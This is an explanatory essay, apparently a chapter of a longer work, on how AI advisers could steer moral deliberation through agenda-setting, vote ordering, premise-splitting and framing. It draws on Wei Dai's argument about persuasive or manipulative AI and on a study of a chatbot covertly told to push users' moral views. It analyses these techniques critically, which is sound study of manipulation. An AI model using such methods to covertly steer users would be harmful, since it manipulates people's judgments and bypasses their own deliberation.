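# How AI advisers' framing and persuasion could determine the outcome of moral deliberation

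## Moral deliberation and the ways an adviser can steer it

People use AI systems as advisers on moral questions, from whether to report a colleague to how a society should treat animals. The adviser answers questions, asks its own and makes suggestions, but the person or group makes the decision. Some philosophers expect humanity to rely on such advisers when it works out what is worth pursuing in the very long run. The way an adviser conducts the conversation might then determine the outcome, even if it never uses force or says anything false.

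Suppose a government picks forty citizens at random and asks them whether the law should protect digital minds, software systems that may have experiences and interests. The members are evenly divided at first, and they consult an AI adviser over several weekends. The adviser begins by asking what people would owe to a being that could suffer but could not prove it. It calls the systems "minds", recounts how confidently earlier societies denied slaves moral concern, and leaves the practical drawbacks of protection to the last day. The panel then recommends that the law protect digital minds.

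A second, identical panel has a different adviser, which opens by asking who would answer in court for what a system does. It calls the systems "software", explains that a developer can train one to profess feelings, points out that someone could copy a rights-holding system a million times overnight, and does not bring up suffering until the last day. This panel recommends against protection. Both advisers say only true things, and either would supply the other's facts if a panel member asked.

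### Deliberation and the long reflection

Moral deliberation is thinking, alone or together, about what is right or valuable, to reach a considered view. AI systems already take part in it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who asked a system about their spending, dating and careers, accepted its verdicts, and adopted its moral vocabulary. Philosophers have proposed more careful designs, and *AI as IA* (2025) contrasts two of them. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine an expert better informed than any human moral expert people trust. Lara and Deckers imagine a Socratic partner that prompts the user to think harder. A Socratic partner could still steer users, though it looks safer because they reach their own conclusions. Both panels also reached their own conclusions, and they diverged from the opening question onward.

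The largest role anyone has proposed for moral deliberation is the "long reflection", an idea of the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord divides humanity's strategy into three phases. Humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then works out how best to use its future, and only then carries out the plan. Proposed lengths for the middle phase, the long reflection, range from centuries to millions of years, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*.

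MacAskill bases his case for so much patience on the historical record. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, reproduces an interview in which MacAskill points to Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. Present-day morality probably contains equally deep mistakes, and technology may make small mistakes more serious. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, a 2018 interview, MacAskill compares the view that people should get what they want with the view that they should have the best experiences. The two views recommend nearly the same things today, but a civilisation with no technical limits might build very different worlds depending on which it followed.

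The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* has a starker example. Totalism, a theory about the value of populations, adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views first subtract a threshold from each person's welfare. If a trillion minds each have welfare of 0.5 and the threshold is 1, the world's value is plus half a trillion under totalism and minus half a trillion under the critical-level view.

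MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the word means any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. One of the conditions he lists is collective deliberation structured so that better arguments win out over time. In 2018, he called it reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they act as advisers in the sense used here, supplying arguments and perhaps new moral experiences while people keep the judgment or hand it over only gradually. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. If so, most of the arguments that anyone weighs will have come from an adviser.

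An early error in this process could be hard to undo. Ord's case for reflecting first is that humanity may be unable to revise what it does afterwards. Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, whose criticism the EA Forum entry reports, argue that virtually eliminating existential risk would itself take irreversible decisions about space settlement, world governance and cognitive enhancement, so humanity would have to act on some conclusions before the reflection had properly begun. An error could also last without being irreversible. Ord describes a civilisation that stays on a bad path for millions of years although it could turn back at any point. This might happen after the digital-minds panel's decision. If protection leads to votes for digital minds, those voters take part in every later review of the question. If the panel refuses protection, an economy grows up around unprotected minds, and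 its owners take part instead.

### What counts as steering

Steering occurs when an adviser's choices, intentionally or not, make one conclusion more likely than another that the same deliberators could have reached. In principle, we could measure it by running the panel many times with the same members, time and facts, varying only which honest and competent presentation the adviser gives. If the share of runs that end in protection changes, the choice of presentation steered the panel by that amount. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which presentation is neutral. It also leaves open whether the steering was bad, since an adviser may steer people toward the right answer.

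Teaching also changes minds. Suppose every competent adviser would tell the panel that a system's saying it feels pain does not prove that it does, and the members drop an argument as a result. That change appears in every run, so it doesn't depend on the adviser's choices. Steering is the part of the change in members' views that varies from one honest presentation to another. Real teachers both teach and steer, because they have to choose what to include in a syllabus.

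This case involves neither coercion nor lying. Coercion changes a person's options, usually through a threat, and an adviser with no power over the panel has nothing to threaten it with. Lying is asserting what one believes to be false, which neither adviser did.

Philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups: manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, and as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each account fits some cases and misses others. For instance, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. This definition covers a slanted description that nobody notices but misses most guilt trips, because the target usually notices them.

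Michael Klenk's account of manipulation is probably the most useful one for AI advisers. On his view, a manipulator influences someone by some method without caring whether it reveals reasons to them. So a company that tunes its adviser's wording to keep users talking manipulates them, even if nobody at the company has an opinion about digital minds. An adviser carefully built to show people good reasons does not manipulate them, but it can still steer them, because it has to start the discussion somewhere.

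Steering can be deliberate. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the researchers told a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and to push users' ratings of an immoral event in a set direction without saying so. Steering can also be unintended. In a 2026 conversation published by the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein discussed how selection against "weird" results of moral reasoning could lock in something mediocre. Developers who mark down strange-sounding answers may not want any particular verdict on digital minds, but the panel may still reach the same verdict as if they had.

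Intention still matters for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the inevitable jostling on a crowded train with a passenger's use of the crush to shove a rival out of the door. Intention also affects how steering can be detected. An investigator can look for a hidden instruction, but a bias that came from training may show up only when someone compares the conclusions reached by users of different advisers.

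### Where the adviser's choices enter

The adviser's influence begins with the questions it raises. "Can it suffer?" and "Who is liable?" are both fair places to start, but they make different facts relevant, and a question that nobody raises goes unanswered. The adviser also chooses the wording, and "switching off a program" and "ending a digital life" may describe the same event. No panel can hear everything true about consciousness, law and computing, so the adviser has to leave most of it out. The order of what remains matters too. A member who has just agreed that suffering matters wherever it occurs will see the liability problem as an obstacle to get around, though the same member might have seen suffering as the complication if liability had come first. Finally, the adviser can affect how settled the debate seems, either by reporting that informed people still disagree or by summarising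 it in a tone that suggests only people who haven't caught up do.

Unlike these five choices, trust favours neither side, but it determines how far each of them can move the panel. For example, selection has less effect on a member who checks the adviser's list of considerations against another source than on one who treats the list as complete.

An adviser's small influences on a deliberation can add up. If a panel starts with even odds of recommending protection, and one of the five choices multiplies those odds by 1.25, the probability rises from 50% to about 56%, which few observers would notice. If all five do so, the odds are multiplied by 1.25⁵, or about 3.05, and the probability rises to 75%. An adviser that leans equally slightly the other way at each choice lowers it to 25%. If greater trust raises the factor to 1.4, the two figures become 84% and 16%. These numbers are invented,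 and they assume that the effects are independent and all point the same way. Random leanings would often cancel out, but leanings that come from one body of training data, or one company's idea of a good answer, have a common cause and need not be random.

### Wei Dai's argument about well-meaning advisers

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that even AI systems that sincerely try to help could corrupt human values. The argument starts from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. They tend to fail in situations that differ from those they were trained on, a problem called distributional shift. They also give confident wrong answers to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to cause such errors.

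Dai sees no reason to think human moral judgment is free of similar faults. People formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range their judgments may be close to random. Questions about digital minds plausibly fall outside it, because people developed their ideas about equal votes and what is lost in death among beings that nobody could copy, pause or edit.

A helpful adviser looks for the options and arguments that people like best after considering them. A powerful enough search will also find whatever triggers strong approval for bad reasons, and the adviser can't tell the two apart from the approval alone. So an adviser could produce moral arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive while sincerely trying to help.

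Dai pairs this with a second problem, deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve someone else. The attacker has an advantage because it is easy to measure whether a target has adopted a given value, which makes it easy to train a system to bring that about. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. People who are certain of simple values can also tell their AI to block every outside message, but people who think they still have something to learn need to stay open to some of them.

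One objection to the analogy is that people can reason explicitly as well as react, can notice when they are confused, and have used explicit reasoning to go far beyond the conditions they evolved in. Dai grants that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that this may often be enough against other humans. But the check fails when both err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, and Dai doubts that it would hold against a much stronger search for persuasive arguments.

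Another reply is that a well-aligned adviser would foresee these problems. If people don't want their values corrupted, an adviser that shares their aims won't want it either, and a system cleverer than Dai will presumably have thought of Dai's problem. Such an adviser could avoid tricks that are already widely recognised. Dai answers that some designs give the adviser only as much concern about corruption as its user has, and many users have little. Even a concerned adviser will meet choices that it cannot settle without consulting people, and it may not know how to consult them without influencing the answer. It has to be cautious enough to avoid corrupting their values without becoming unable to act. An adviser that foresees it might steer the panel still doesn't know which of the two recommendations the panel would have reached uncorrupted.

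*Can AI do philosophy?*, which Adelstein wrote under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. The essay puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and it expects such systems to come closer than humans even if they fall short. Being steered by them might then be an improvement. Among other methods, the essay proposes that human philosophers grade the first AI systems for philosophical skill and that each generation then grade the next. Dai's worry applies to the first step, where humans do the grading. People can assess progress in philosophy only by their own judgment, and it may be easier for AI systems to game that judgment than to make progress. Dai's June 2026 conversation with Forethought also covered AI "superpersuasion" and whether anyone can trust AI on such questions before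 solving "metaphilosophy", the problem of how philosophical inquiry works.

### Why the answer depends on metaethics

A reader of Dai's argument asked how a person's values could be wrong, since there seems to be nothing else to compare them with. That is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, an adviser's steering can lead people to false moral beliefs, and at most one of the two panels gave the correct answer. But these errors might be corrected over time. MacAskill, who is sympathetic to realism, hopes that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct view. If they did not, he would be more doubtful that there was a fact to find. If people are drawn to the truth strongly enough, early steering would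 only delay them, but MacAskill is not confident that the attraction is that strong in a disorderly world. Even if people did converge, their agreement would be evidence of truth only if they reached it independently, and people who all consulted the same adviser might agree because of the adviser.

Suppose instead that a person's values are whatever they would endorse after reflecting well. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would make the AI's task easier, because one can check what people would care about under given conditions. That seems right if reflecting well always leads a person to the same values. But if the panel would endorse protection after one honest and fully informed discussion and reject it after another, the adviser has no single answer to find. The adviser's choice of discussion then helps decide what the panel's values become, even though nobody has made a mistake.

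People can still object to some of the ways they were led to a conclusion. A panel might disown its recommendation if it learned that its adviser had ordered the arguments to sway it. But disowning the recommendation would require reflection, which an adviser could also steer. Ord expects that if ethics comes down to something like what people happen to like, some disagreements will prove intractable and people will have to aim for the best achievable compromise. In that case, steering changes the positions people bring to the bargaining.

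*For A Deep Reflection* argues that the case for careful thought does not depend on realism, since someone who denies that beauty is objective can still think carefully about how to make the universe beautiful. Concern about advisers steering deliberation does not depend on realism either, but the remedies differ. A realist will want independent checks that could expose a mistake, such as advisers built by different groups in different ways. Someone who thinks that values are determined by reflection has no such mistake to look for, and has to ask which kinds of influence people would accept, preferably before the adviser has said anything.

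## Choosing which moral questions are discussed

The two panels on digital minds diverged at the first question their advisers asked. Agenda-setting is influence over which questions people consider, which answers they choose from, and the order in which they decide. An adviser can, for example, keep a question from arising. Political scientists and economists have long studied agenda-setting in committees and electorates, and much of what they found also applies to AI advisers.

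### Keeping a question from arising

In the 1950s, researchers studying local politics mostly looked at who got their way when a community made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that this approach overlooks disputes that never reach a decision, as when a town council never votes on pollution. They described "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures.

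Bachrach and Baratz used the word "power" only for cases in which one party can threaten another, so in their terms an adviser has influence but no power. Yet a question can go unasked without any threat. If the second panel's adviser had never mentioned suffering and no member had thought of it, the panel would have debated liability and copying and then voted without realizing it had missed anything.

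Such an omission can be unintentional. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes the theory for failing to separate issues that someone covertly suppressed from issues that a society's general biases kept out of view. Both can happen with an AI adviser. A company might instruct its adviser never to discuss whether the company's own products can suffer, or the adviser might skip the topic because few of its training texts discuss it.

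In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes went further and argued that the most effective power shapes what people want and notice, so that they never form a grievance. It is hard for an observer to distinguish such people from people who are simply content. Comparing identical panels with different advisers would help. If members of one panel hear about suffering once and then give it great weight, the other panel's silence about it probably wasn't settled indifference.

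In the classic study of agenda-setting by the press, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They compared the answers with the amount of news coverage each issue received and, in 1972, reported a correlation above 0.9. The correlation doesn't establish whether the coverage shaped voters' priorities or reflected them. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) point out that search engines and social media later spread agenda-setting influence among many sources, and argue that a few widely used language models could concentrate it again.

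### Fixing the options and the sequence of votes

Suppose the panel of forty agrees on the question and has three options, which are (A) full legal rights for digital minds, (B) welfare rules that forbid cruel treatment, and (C) no protection. Fourteen members rank them A, B, C. Thirteen rank them B, C, A because they think rights are the most dangerous option. The other thirteen rank them C, A, B. They put welfare rules last because they think adopting them without rights would mean admitting that the systems matter while still letting people own them.

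In pairwise votes, A beats B by 27 to 13, B beats C by 27 to 13, and C beats A by 26 to 14. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to some other option. If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins.

| Option held back | First vote | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| A (full rights) | B beats C | A beats B |
| B (welfare rules) | C beats A | B beats C |
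| C (no protection) | A beats B | C beats A |

Suppose most of a panel prefers rights to welfare rules, most prefers welfare rules to no protection, and most prefers no protection to rights. If an adviser suggests comparing welfare rules with no protection first, and then comparing the winner with rights, the panel will choose rights, although nobody's opinion has changed. The adviser can also determine the result by leaving out an option. The panel chooses rights if no protection is left out, welfare rules if rights are left out, and no protection if welfare rules are left out.

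Members who know the schedule can vote strategically. If A is held back, the thirteen who rank it last can vote for C in the first round, although they prefer B, so that C goes on to beat A. But the sequence still decides the outcome. When everyone votes strategically, holding back A produces C, holding back B produces A, and holding back C produces B, so an adviser that expects strategic voting only needs a different sequence. Earlier theorists had found that strategic voting greatly weakens an agenda setter, but they had considered only one type of agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that the setter regains influence when it can use any type that ordinary parliamentary practice permits.

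The cycle in this example depends on the members who rank the options C, A, B. If all members judged the options only by how close each came to their own preferred amount of protection, nobody would rank B, the middle option, last. The median member's favourite would then win every pairwise vote, whatever order the votes were held in. Cycles become a serious problem when people disagree about more than one thing.

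Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that an agenda setter can sometimes lead voters, by a series of majority votes, from any policy to almost any other. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out the conditions. Each policy is a point in a space of two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. For every point, some majority prefers another, which is almost always true in such a space. Voters always vote for the option they prefer, and the setter knows their preferences and can introduce proposals one at a time. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences.

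For example, suppose one scale from 0 to 10 measures how much the law protects digital minds, and another measures how strictly it holds developers responsible for what their systems do. Three equal blocs of voters have their ideal policies at (3, 3), (7, 3) and (3, 7), and current law is at (4, 4).

| Vote | Policy so far | New proposal | Blocs that prefer the new proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | (5.9, 5.9) | (7, 3) and (3, 7) |
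| 2 | (5.9, 5.9) | (5.9, 0.2) | (3, 3) and (7, 3) |
| 3 | (5.9, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | (3, 3) and (3, 7) |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.2) | (9.7, 9.7) | (7, 3) and (3, 7) |

Every proposal passes by two blocs to one. After four votes, the group has replaced a moderate law with one near the maximum on both scales, and all three blocs prefer the original law.

Real voters would probably balk at some of these steps. The first vote brings policy closer to the bloc at (7, 3) by reducing the distance from 3.16 to 3.10, a gain most people would not notice. The third vote abolishes nearly all the existing protection. Feld and colleagues show that agendas leading away from the centre usually need either large swings like this one or an impractical number of votes. They measure the difficulty by drawing every line that has no more than half the voters' ideals on either side, then finding the smallest circle that touches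 all those lines. The smaller this circle, called the "yolk", the more strongly majority votes pull policy back to the centre. Some parliamentary rules also require a final vote between the surviving proposal and the status quo. In the example, (9.7, 9.7) would lose that vote unanimously, so a panel can easily protect itself by comparing its final recommendation with its starting point.

An AI adviser may come closer to McKelvey's agenda setter than most human chairs do. If it has talked privately with all forty members, it may know roughly how each would vote on a proposal nobody has made yet. Options also tend to come up one at a time in conversation, which makes it hard for members to plan ahead.

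Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested agenda influence in a large flying club they belonged to, which had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, over which members strongly disagreed. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, a series of questions that each divided the remaining options into groups. They then ran laboratory committees in which they could vary the agenda and knew everyone's preferences, because members earned different sums depending on which option won. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that controlling the agenda can be enough by itself to control a group's decision in a range of circumstances, though they did not know how wide that range was.

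An adviser could easily use this method with the digital-minds panel, because three natural opening questions lead to three different outcomes. Suppose members always vote for the group of options that contains their favourite. If the adviser first asks whether digital minds should have full rights, the panel votes no by 26 to 14 and then chooses welfare rules over no protection. If it first asks whether the law should protect them at all, the panel votes yes by 27 to 13 and then chooses full rights over welfare rules. If it first asks whether to accept a halfway measure, the panel votes no by 27 to 13 and then chooses no protection over full rights.

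In the laboratory committees, payments fixed what each member wanted, whereas people deliberating about moral questions may change their minds. This might weaken the agenda's effect, if discussion brings them closer together, or strengthen it, if the first question also affects what they come to care about. People also may not resist an agenda that favours whoever controls it. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, a later laboratory experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, found that committee members only weakly punished chairs who arranged the votes in their own favour. The chairs had often returned other members' support. An AI adviser has no votes to trade, but it is useful to the people it influences, so they may be similarly forgiving.

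### Splitting a question into premises

An adviser can also reverse a group's answer by dividing the question into parts. Suppose three people agree that the law should protect digital minds if and only if two premises are true: (p) some of these systems can suffer, and (q) the law should protect anything that can suffer.

| | Premise p | Premise q | Protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
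| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person has reasoned consistently, yet both premises pass by two votes to one and the conclusion fails by two votes to one. The group therefore supports protection if the adviser puts the premises to a vote and lets the conclusion follow, but rejects protection if the adviser puts only the conclusion to a vote.

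In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts where several judges decide a case together. List and Pettit give a starker example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Different majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable, but all three reject the sacrifice because each doubts a different premise.

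Larger groups have the same problem. If 24 of the 40 panel members accept each premise, and their views on the two premises are unrelated, only about 14 accept both. With a third premise of the same kind, about nine accept all three. So the more premises an adviser splits an argument into, the less support its conclusion may have, even when each premise passes.

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can handle every combination of rational individual judgments, treat all members and all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. A group must therefore give up at least one of these conditions, for instance by letting its votes on the premises override its vote on the conclusion. An adviser that structures the discussion may make this choice for the group without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

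Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, shows how someone could exploit this. In one example, the chair of a central bank wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. The chair instead asks them to vote on whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies that prices will rise. Different majorities accept these two propositions, which together entail that prices will rise, a conclusion the board would have rejected in a direct vote. Dietrich finds that almost all the rules theorists have proposed for combining judgments allow some manipulation of this kind.

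Going through the premises is often good practice because it makes people examine their reasons, and an adviser that does so may help the panel think more clearly. List and Pettit do not claim that the vote on the conclusion is always the one to follow. But a group that votes on both the premises and the conclusion will discover the conflict between the two results. It can then reopen a premise, accept the conclusion, or admit that it is undecided.

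A person thinking alone can lose track of doubt much as a group does when it combines votes. Suppose someone is 70% confident that some digital systems can suffer, and 70% confident that the law should protect them if they can. If protection requires both, they should be only 49% confident in it. A Socratic adviser that asks for a yes or no at each step will get two yeses and can then say that protection follows. The person then accepts a conclusion they should consider slightly more likely to be false than true.

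### What chatbots raise and leave out

In a conversation with one person, an adviser sets the agenda mostly through the considerations it raises without being asked. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides some evidence about these, using MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. When three leading models of the time answered 100 of the dilemmas freely, they earned 68% to 72% of the available marks. When asked instead to list the points themselves, they included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. For four small models, the figures were 54% to 58% in free answers and 81% to 86% in lists.

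The models could apparently identify considerations that they left out of ordinary answers. However, some of the gap comes from how the philosophers worded their points. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that points should be general, and rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Some of the philosophers' points also concern the clarity of the reasoning rather than its content. Zhu and Lazar add that a good answer shouldn't include everything, and that what a model includes depends substantially on how its developers fine-tuned it. This defends the models' competence, but it also means that developers' choices affect which considerations users hear.

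Across eleven models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 instances of a consideration that only the model listed, and 2,542 that only the philosopher listed. They had picked dilemmas on which the philosophers seemed to have the most to add, so the comparison favoured the philosophers. An adviser could therefore raise many considerations that a person hadn't thought of, at least if the person asks for a list.

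Unless prompted otherwise, models seem to rely on the standard moral debates. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models recognised classic cases such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. They connected the cases to well-known moral theories and described the usual controversies before choosing an answer. This is a good introduction for someone new to ethics, but most of these debates are about human beings, so an adviser that relies on them may be slow to raise questions specific to digital minds.

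Peter and colleagues studied how training changes which topics a model mentions. They asked 29 models for the best or most promising solution to climate change, using 64 wordings and repeating each 50 times. They then sorted the solutions in the resulting 92,800 answers into 48 topics. For eight model families, they compared the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version its developer trained further to serve as an assistant. They found that this further training narrows the range of solutions models present, and that a model specialised in climate questions can help preserve a broader range.

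Their prompts typically asked for one sentence about the best solution, which tends to produce a narrow answer. An adviser writing several paragraphs might mention far more. Still, small changes in how often a topic comes up can matter to someone who asks only once. If a model mentions an idea in one answer out of fifty, a user who asks once has a 2% chance of seeing it, and one who asks five times has about a 10% chance.

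An adviser also affects the agenda when it suggests what to discuss next. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the ethics coach experiment described earlier, the researchers told the chatbot to end each round with a "key question" to keep the conversation going. A user who answers such a question lets the adviser choose the next topic, perhaps without noticing. The key question was only one of many instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of the change in users' values it caused. Measuring that would require varying only the closing questions while keeping the chatbot's answers the same.

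### Whether users set their own agenda

Users have some control over the agenda because they write the prompts. They can change the subject, reject the adviser's question or consult someone else, so the adviser does not have the monopoly that McKelvey's theorem assumes. This matters most for people who already know the subject. A lawyer who asks an adviser about liability for AI systems, for example, probably knows which related questions the answer has skipped.

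A panel member who has never thought about copying digital minds will not ask how copying would affect elections, but can still ask what the discussion has missed. The usual objection, that people cannot ask about considerations they have never come across, therefore overstates the problem. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that this simple request would bring up many considerations that a model leaves out of an ordinary answer.

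A member who can make this request still depends on the adviser, though. The member has to think of asking, and people who believe they have already covered a question have little reason to. The adviser also selects what goes on the new list, and someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell what is missing from it. In a deliberation that lasts several weekends, the adviser partly shapes the prompts too, because members ask about ideas it gave them earlier.

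When a group uses an AI adviser, someone also has to choose and configure it. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, points out that public bodies effectively let unelected private companies decide what counts as relevant information in AI-assisted deliberation. Panel members who write all their own prompts would still depend on those companies' decisions.

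Peter and colleagues cite several studies finding that models from different developers increasingly give similar answers, so a second AI adviser may leave out the same things as the first. They also cite a study of 27 models whose answers contained a narrower set of claims than basic web searches did. A panel that wants to know what its adviser has missed may learn more from an ordinary web search than from another chatbot.

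## How the wording of options changes moral judgments

Once a panel has settled which options to consider, its adviser has to describe them. A framing effect occurs when a person would judge the same facts differently if they were described in different words, even though the two descriptions don't differ in anything that matters morally. Panel members normally read only one description, so they rarely get a chance to notice the effect in themselves.

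### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under Program C, and that Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C is the same program as A, and D the same as B. The reversal also appeared among university faculty and physicians, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found substantial framing effects among professional philosophers.

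Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If the question is how many people a program saves, the reference point is 600 deaths and every survivor is a gain. If the question is how many die, the reference point is no deaths and every death is a loss. Each additional life saved or lost makes less difference to people than the one before.

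Suppose the felt value of an outcome grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain program looks better. Losing 400 people for certain feels like −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like −16.3, so the gamble looks better. Tversky and Kahneman add that people give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities, which makes a sure gain seem even better and a sure loss even worse.

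They also found that people choose differently when they consider two decisions separately than when they consider them together. They offered 150 people a choice between a sure $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, together with a choice between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73% of people, and only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. Yet the popular pair amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair is better, with the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When another 86 people saw the combined figures, all of them chose the better pair. An adviser that asks about two policies separately may likewise get a pair of answers that nobody would choose together.

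In another example, most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. They reversed this preference when the question had two stages. There was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and if it did, one program would lose 75 lives for certain and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall probabilities were the same, but people chose as though the virus were certain to carry the disease. An adviser could produce the same effect by saying "suppose these systems can suffer" and then asking which law the panel prefers.

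### When different words carry different information

Some critics doubt that the descriptions in these experiments are equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. That reader could reasonably like the first program and dislike the second. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) reply in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that this objection needs checking case by case, and that judgments are still unreliable wherever the descriptions are equivalent.

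One way to check whether two descriptions differ only in wording is to ask whether someone who knew all the facts could accept both. "Saved" and "not killed" often fail this test. If a company keeps running a digital mind that it could have deleted, it has not killed the mind, but saying that the company saved it implies that something else was threatening the mind.

In the trolley problem, diverting the trolley saves five people and kills one, and readers know both facts whichever one the question mentions. Yet people are more likely to approve of diverting it when the question describes this as saving the five. *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) found that this kind of change in wording strongly affected answers to dilemmas with identical outcomes.

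"Fetus" and "unborn child" are harder to classify. They refer to the same organism, but "child" groups it with beings that almost everyone thinks it is wrong to kill, and the two sides disagree partly about whether it belongs in that group. A reader whose judgment depends on which term is used may have accepted a moral premise that nobody argued for. "Minds" and "software" could have had the same effect on the two panels.

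An adviser's choice of words can also be evidence of its judgment. A panel member who hears "ending a digital life" may infer that a well-informed adviser considers the digital system a life. The inference is fair if the adviser chose the phrase based on information about that system, but not if it copied the phrase from the member's question.

Finding a neutral wording isn't easy. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a study of AI advice on risky decisions, compares gain and loss wordings with a "neutral" wording that still states the chance of a positive outcome.

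### How large the effect is

McDonald and colleagues combined the results of 146 experiments, which had 49,564 participants in total. Each experiment described a moral choice once by its good outcomes, such as lives saved, and once by its bad ones. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average judgments divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. When different people read the two wordings, the average *d* was 0.50. Roughly speaking, if 50% of people approved of an option under one wording, about 69% would approve under the other.

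This is probably an overestimate. Few small studies with weak results had been published, and many results fell right around the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues added estimated results for 93 missing studies and got a corrected average of 0.22. By the same conversion, approval would rise from 50% to about 59%. In an evenly divided panel of forty, the uncorrected effect would shift about eight votes and the corrected effect three or four. The correction assumes that the missing results mirror the published ones, so 0.22 is uncertain too.

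They also tested whether the effect depended on the scenario or the participants, using the uncorrected figures.

| Comparison | Average *d* | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Original disease problem / modified versions | 0.54 / 0.53 | No |
| Human lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / non-students | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
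| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

The effect also appears among non-students and outside laboratories. However, about 85% of the measurements in these scenario comparisons came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. The evidence is therefore strong for gambles with lives but much weaker for questions such as whether each copy of a digital mind should have a vote.

When the same people read both wordings, the average effect was 0.67. McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing this with the 0.50, because the two calculations use different standard deviations. But the result does show that people can read both descriptions and still judge them differently.

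Framing research has also held up better than some related research. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts it with research on priming (the idea that barely noticeable cues influence people's judgments), which has had a series of failed replications.

### Whether framing makes moral intuitions unreliable

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the meta-analysis, had earlier used framing effects to attack moral intuitionism. Intuitionists hold that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, argued roughly as follows:

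1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions need support from inference.
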